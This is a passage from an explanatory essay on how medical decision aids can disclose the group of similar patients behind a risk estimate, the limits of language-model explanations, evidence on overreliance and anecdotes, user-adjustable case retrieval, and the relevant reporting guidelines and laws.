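| Features | Used: age, diabetes, kidney function. Ignored: your surgeon and the rest of your record |
| Estimate | 5 of the 25 had a complication (20%). Range allowing for chance: 9% to 39% |
| Larger group | All 800 patients with reduced kidney function: 12% (10% to 14%) |
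| Your surgeon | All 150 of your surgeon's patients, whatever their health: 2% (1% to 6%) |
| Advice | Against the operation, because you want a risk below 10%. This could change if you would accept a risk above 20%, if your kidney result is out of date, or if your surgeon's low rate also holds for patients like you |

The outcome line prevents the confusion that the sleep apnea tool caused. Its time span also matters, because a longer span would include more complications.

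"Compared with" has to describe the group in terms Ana can check against herself. "Patients like you" would not be enough because it omits how those patients are like her.

She can tell from the number of cases that the group is small. A real aid should also name the hospitals and years the records came from, because both can change an estimate, as the English heart disease study and the ovarian cancer models showed.

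Ignored features are the hardest to list, since a medical record can contain thousands. The useful ones to name are those that probably affect the risk or that a patient would expect to count. For Ana, these include her surgeon, who meets both criteria, but not her eye colour.

The estimate gives the count before the percentage so that Ana can see how much each patient affects the percentage. One more complication would have raised it to 24%. The estimate's range accounts only for chance, so the next two lines are needed.

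With dozens of groups available, a developer could pick two alternatives that happen to agree with the main estimate. It would be fairer to pick the two that best address its weaknesses. The main estimate is based on very few people, so one alternative should be the kidney group, which is much larger and still shares the condition that raises Ana's risk more than her age does. The main estimate also ignores her surgeon, so the other should be the rate among that surgeon's own patients. The 8% rate for older patients would be less useful because it ignores her kidneys, and the surgeon's 2% rate already shows her that the advice could be reversed.

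The last line separates the estimate from what Ana wants. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several illnesses might find this risk low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more information.

An aid that uses a fitted model could list the model's predictors and give an effective sample size, since it has no group of 25 similar patients to count. An aid that used partial pooling would have to state the wider group and how much weight that group received.

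These lines show the rule but do little to justify it. The evidence that each feature predicts complications, and the reasons for leaving others out, would fill several pages. The aid could link to those pages for a doctor who wants to challenge the rule, provided that someone at the hospital can answer the challenge.

### What a language model's explanation can establish

A developer could have a language model write the justification. For example, the model might read the records that a search program retrieved and explain that Ben resembles Ana because both have diabetes and poor kidney function. Ana's doctor can then check the records to see whether the two patients share these features.

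The model's explanation can't show why the search program picked Ben. The embedding determined that before the model read his record, and it may have placed the two patients close together because their clinics use the same form. The explanation also can't show what influenced the model's estimate. Qwen3's answers followed the number of deaths among the patients in its prompt, and a model's estimate could depend on those deaths even if its explanation mentions only kidneys.

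A developer needs an experiment to find out whether the aid chose Ben as Ana's closest match because of her diabetes. The developer can delete diabetes from Ana's record and repeat the search. If Ben still comes first, the match did not depend on diabetes. The developer can also change the retrieved patients' outcomes to test whether the aid's estimate depends on them. The aid should take the facts it discloses from the search program's settings and logs, and use the language model at most to put them into plain words.

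There is also evidence that explanations make people follow advice more without making them better at judging it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they saw them with a neutral explanation than when they saw them alone, but their own predictions were no more accurate. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and disagreed with a person's first answer. When the explanation was text, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer in 73% of these cases, compared with 37% for people with experience. When it was a bar chart, the experienced group switched in 59%.

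Medical training does not fully protect people from bad AI advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which lay people followed wrong advice more readily than experienced doctors did. Ana is therefore more likely to follow wrong advice from an aid she uses alone than from one she uses with her doctor.

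All these studies tested explanations that supported a recommendation. A disclosure like Ana's also gives figures that conflict with the recommendation, which might make people more critical, but none of the studies tested that.

### Decisions made with similar cases on screen

The best evidence on showing people similar cases comes from radiology, where a program can search for past scans that look like a new one. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, tested such a program with 36 radiologists at a Berlin hospital, most of whom had little experience with scans of the eye socket. Each diagnosed four cases with the program and four without, and could use Google and reference websites for all eight. A specialist who didn't know which diagnoses were made with the program counted a diagnosis as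 correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

The program raised accuracy from 63% to 74%, which was only just statistically significant, and hardly changed reading time. Smaller studies of lung scans suggest the same. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* reports one with trainee radiologists and cites earlier ones led by Haubold and Pogarell.

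| Study | Readers | Correct without similar cases | Correct with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumberger and colleagues | Radiologists | 63% | 74% |
| *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* | Trainees | 36% | 54% |
| Haubold and colleagues | Residents | 18% | 34% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | Students | 30% | 85% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | Residents | 61% | 93% |

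The trainees' improvement could easily be due to chance. Haubold's and Pogarell's teams compared using the program with having no reference material, which probably made the program look more useful than it would be in practice.

The averages also hide drops in accuracy on individual cases. In the Berlin study, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 cases and fell for nine. In three of those nine, two of three radiologists were right without the program and none of three were right with it. Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether misleading matches caused this. The radiologists consulted other sources in about 20% of readings with the program available, compared with 70% without it. Those who used both the program and other sources were right 83% of the time, compared with 71% for those who used only the program. However, they had chosen to look further, so the extra sources may not explain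 the difference.

*Mind the gap*, a review of such programs, lists greater diagnostic confidence among their uses, but confidence is a benefit only if it goes with accuracy. In Berlin, radiologists expressed sufficient or high confidence in 78% of diagnoses with the program and 74% without it, a smaller increase than in their accuracy.

These results may not apply to Ana. A radiologist may recognise a rare tumour from a scan, and the database holds the confirmed diagnosis. Ana's past patients had different outcomes, so she can't find the answer to her question in any single case.

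### When one patient outweighs the rate

Showing individual patients creates another difficulty, because a story can affect people more than a statistic that already includes it. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches had persisted. Her story added no evidence, because she had no side effects and the 12.7% failure rate already included her. But people who read it thought the treatment was less effective and were less willing to give it to their children.

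The researchers then tried to weaken the effect, but adding a success story alongside Jamie's did not reliably cancel it. In an experiment with 1,539 people, some saw an icon array, a grid of 100 small figures coloured by outcome. The grid raised confidence in the treatment by about two thirds as much as Jamie's story lowered it, but the story lowered confidence just as much with the grid as without it. The effect appeared again among 1,408 people who read real decision aids on reproductive health and patients' stories taken from sources such as online forums.

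If Ana's aid showed her one of the 25 matches at random, there would be a 20% chance of picking someone who had a complication. Two patients in her position could then read opposite stories. A grid of all 25 would show every outcome. Her doctor may still want to read individual records to check that the matches make sense. The aid could hide the outcomes until the doctor has judged how similar the patients are, so that a frightening result doesn't influence that judgement.

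### Could several estimates confuse people?

Ana's disclosure contains three estimates, each with a range. Some patients may find this harder to use or less reassuring than a single number. But the patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A published calculator for brain injury already shows one patient's risk of death or severe disability as 59%, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%, while another calculator for the same condition gives no interval.

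*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides some evidence that people override wrong AI advice less often when it comes in parts. Participants received either one combined recommendation or separate advice based on each type of data. Explanations made people rely on the AI slightly more appropriately overall, but they overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38% of the time) as without (40%). The parts of a recommendation are not the same as rival estimates from different groups of patients, so this is only indirect evidence about Ana's aid. It does suggest that developers should test a display of rival estimates before assuming that more figures will make people more careful.

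An aid could limit the burden by showing alternatives only when they would change the advice. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants disliked getting the same types of argument for every case and thought explanations should depend on how complex or ambiguous a case was. The aid could calculate estimates from several reasonable groups and compare each estimate with the patient's threshold. If all the groups led to the same advice, the aid could report that in one sentence. Ana's groups lead to conflicting advice, so she would see the alternatives.

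### Letting users change the class

Seeing how a system chose similar cases is of limited use if users can't change the choice. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that let pathologists change it. The system searched for past tissue images that resembled a new one, and pathologists could refine the search by cropping the image to the part that mattered, marking results they wanted more of, or moving a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

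The sliders work by moving the search to another part of the embedding. Pathologists first label images that do and don't show a feature. A simple program finds the boundary that best separates the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, V, points towards more of the feature. If q is the embedding of the new image and s is the slider's setting, the system searches for the nearest neighbours of

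$$q'=q+sV$$

The three-number example from the first section shows the effect, though the real embeddings had 128 numbers. Ana's record was (1, 2, 2), and Ben was her nearest neighbour. Suppose the direction for some feature is (0, 0, 4) and a doctor sets the slider to 0.5. The program now searches from (1, 2, 4). Ben's similarity falls from 0.89 to 0.73 and Carla's rises from 0.75 to 0.88, so Carla becomes the nearest neighbour.

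Twelve pathologists diagnosed six prostate images that others had disagreed about, three with the system and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated the refined results as more useful (4.7 out of 7, against 3.7) and trusted the system's abilities more (6.0 against 4.7), and all 12 preferred it. But their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting small differences would take a full clinical trial. The study therefore shows that control increases trust, but leaves open whether the extra trust was deserved.

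The pathologists also used the tools to check the program's results. When it returned surprising images, they wondered whether it had made a mistake or detected something they had missed. Some cropped out the part of the search image they thought was skewing the results and searched again. Ana's doctor could similarly remove diabetes from the matching and see whether the estimate changed, which would test the aid better than reading its explanation.

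Users who can adjust the search may keep adjusting it until they like the answer. One pathologist worried about adding a subjective interpretation to the search, "hoping to get that response back". Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions but warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

When groups are small, users can easily find one that gives the answer they want. Suppose everyone like Ana has a 20% risk of complications, and she tries different groups of 25 such people. Each group has about a 10% chance of containing two complications or fewer, which would put its rate below her threshold and favor the operation. If she tries ten groups with no patients in common, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fall below it. A surgeon who wanted to operate could do the same.

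An aid can reduce this risk without locking the settings. Ana and her doctor should always be able to correct a fact, such as an old kidney result. She should also be free to change how much risk she would accept, because that affects the advice, not the estimate. Changes to the matching features need more care, so the aid could ask for a reason before it shows the new rate, keep the original estimate on screen and record how many versions the user has tried. The Stanford staff took similar care when they loosened criteria based on the number of patients, not the results. Cai and colleagues also suggest pointing out refinements the user hasn't tried.

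Some objections should also reach the developer. If many doctors ask why the aid ignores the surgeon when matching cases, changing one patient's search won't fix the problem for other patients.

### What reporting guidelines and laws ask for

Existing standards mostly concern a model as a whole. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist for researchers who publish prediction models. Researchers who follow it report where and when the data were collected, who was eligible, how they defined and selected the predictors, how they handled missing data, and the full formula, so readers can see most of the choices behind a fitted model. But TRIPOD covers articles, not what appears on a doctor's screen, and it has no item on how a patient's estimate would change under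 another reasonable set of choices.

TRIPOD+AI updated the checklist for machine learning in 2024. According to Gray and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI and two other guidelines for medical AI, CLAIM and DECIDE-AI, do not consistently cover the uncertainty of a model's outputs or how a tool presents that uncertainty. They say this is because the guidelines focus more on developing and testing models than on using them.

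The main laws go further in some respects. A 2024 US rule on certified medical record software required developers to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the criteria for choosing the training data. A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, but only if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on how it applies this condition. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so it would not apply if Ana used the aid by herself.

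The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that help the organisations using them interpret the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, including some about life and health insurance. A customer refused cover might argue that the explanation should name the group the insurer compared them with, but the Act doesn't mention such groups.

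Regulators have been revising parts of these American and European rules since late 2025, so developers need to check which versions and dates apply. None of the rules, as first adopted, specifically required an aid to identify the past cases behind an individual answer, or to show what answer another reasonable group of cases would have produced. A hospital that wants a disclosure like Ana's will probably have to ask for one when buying the aid.
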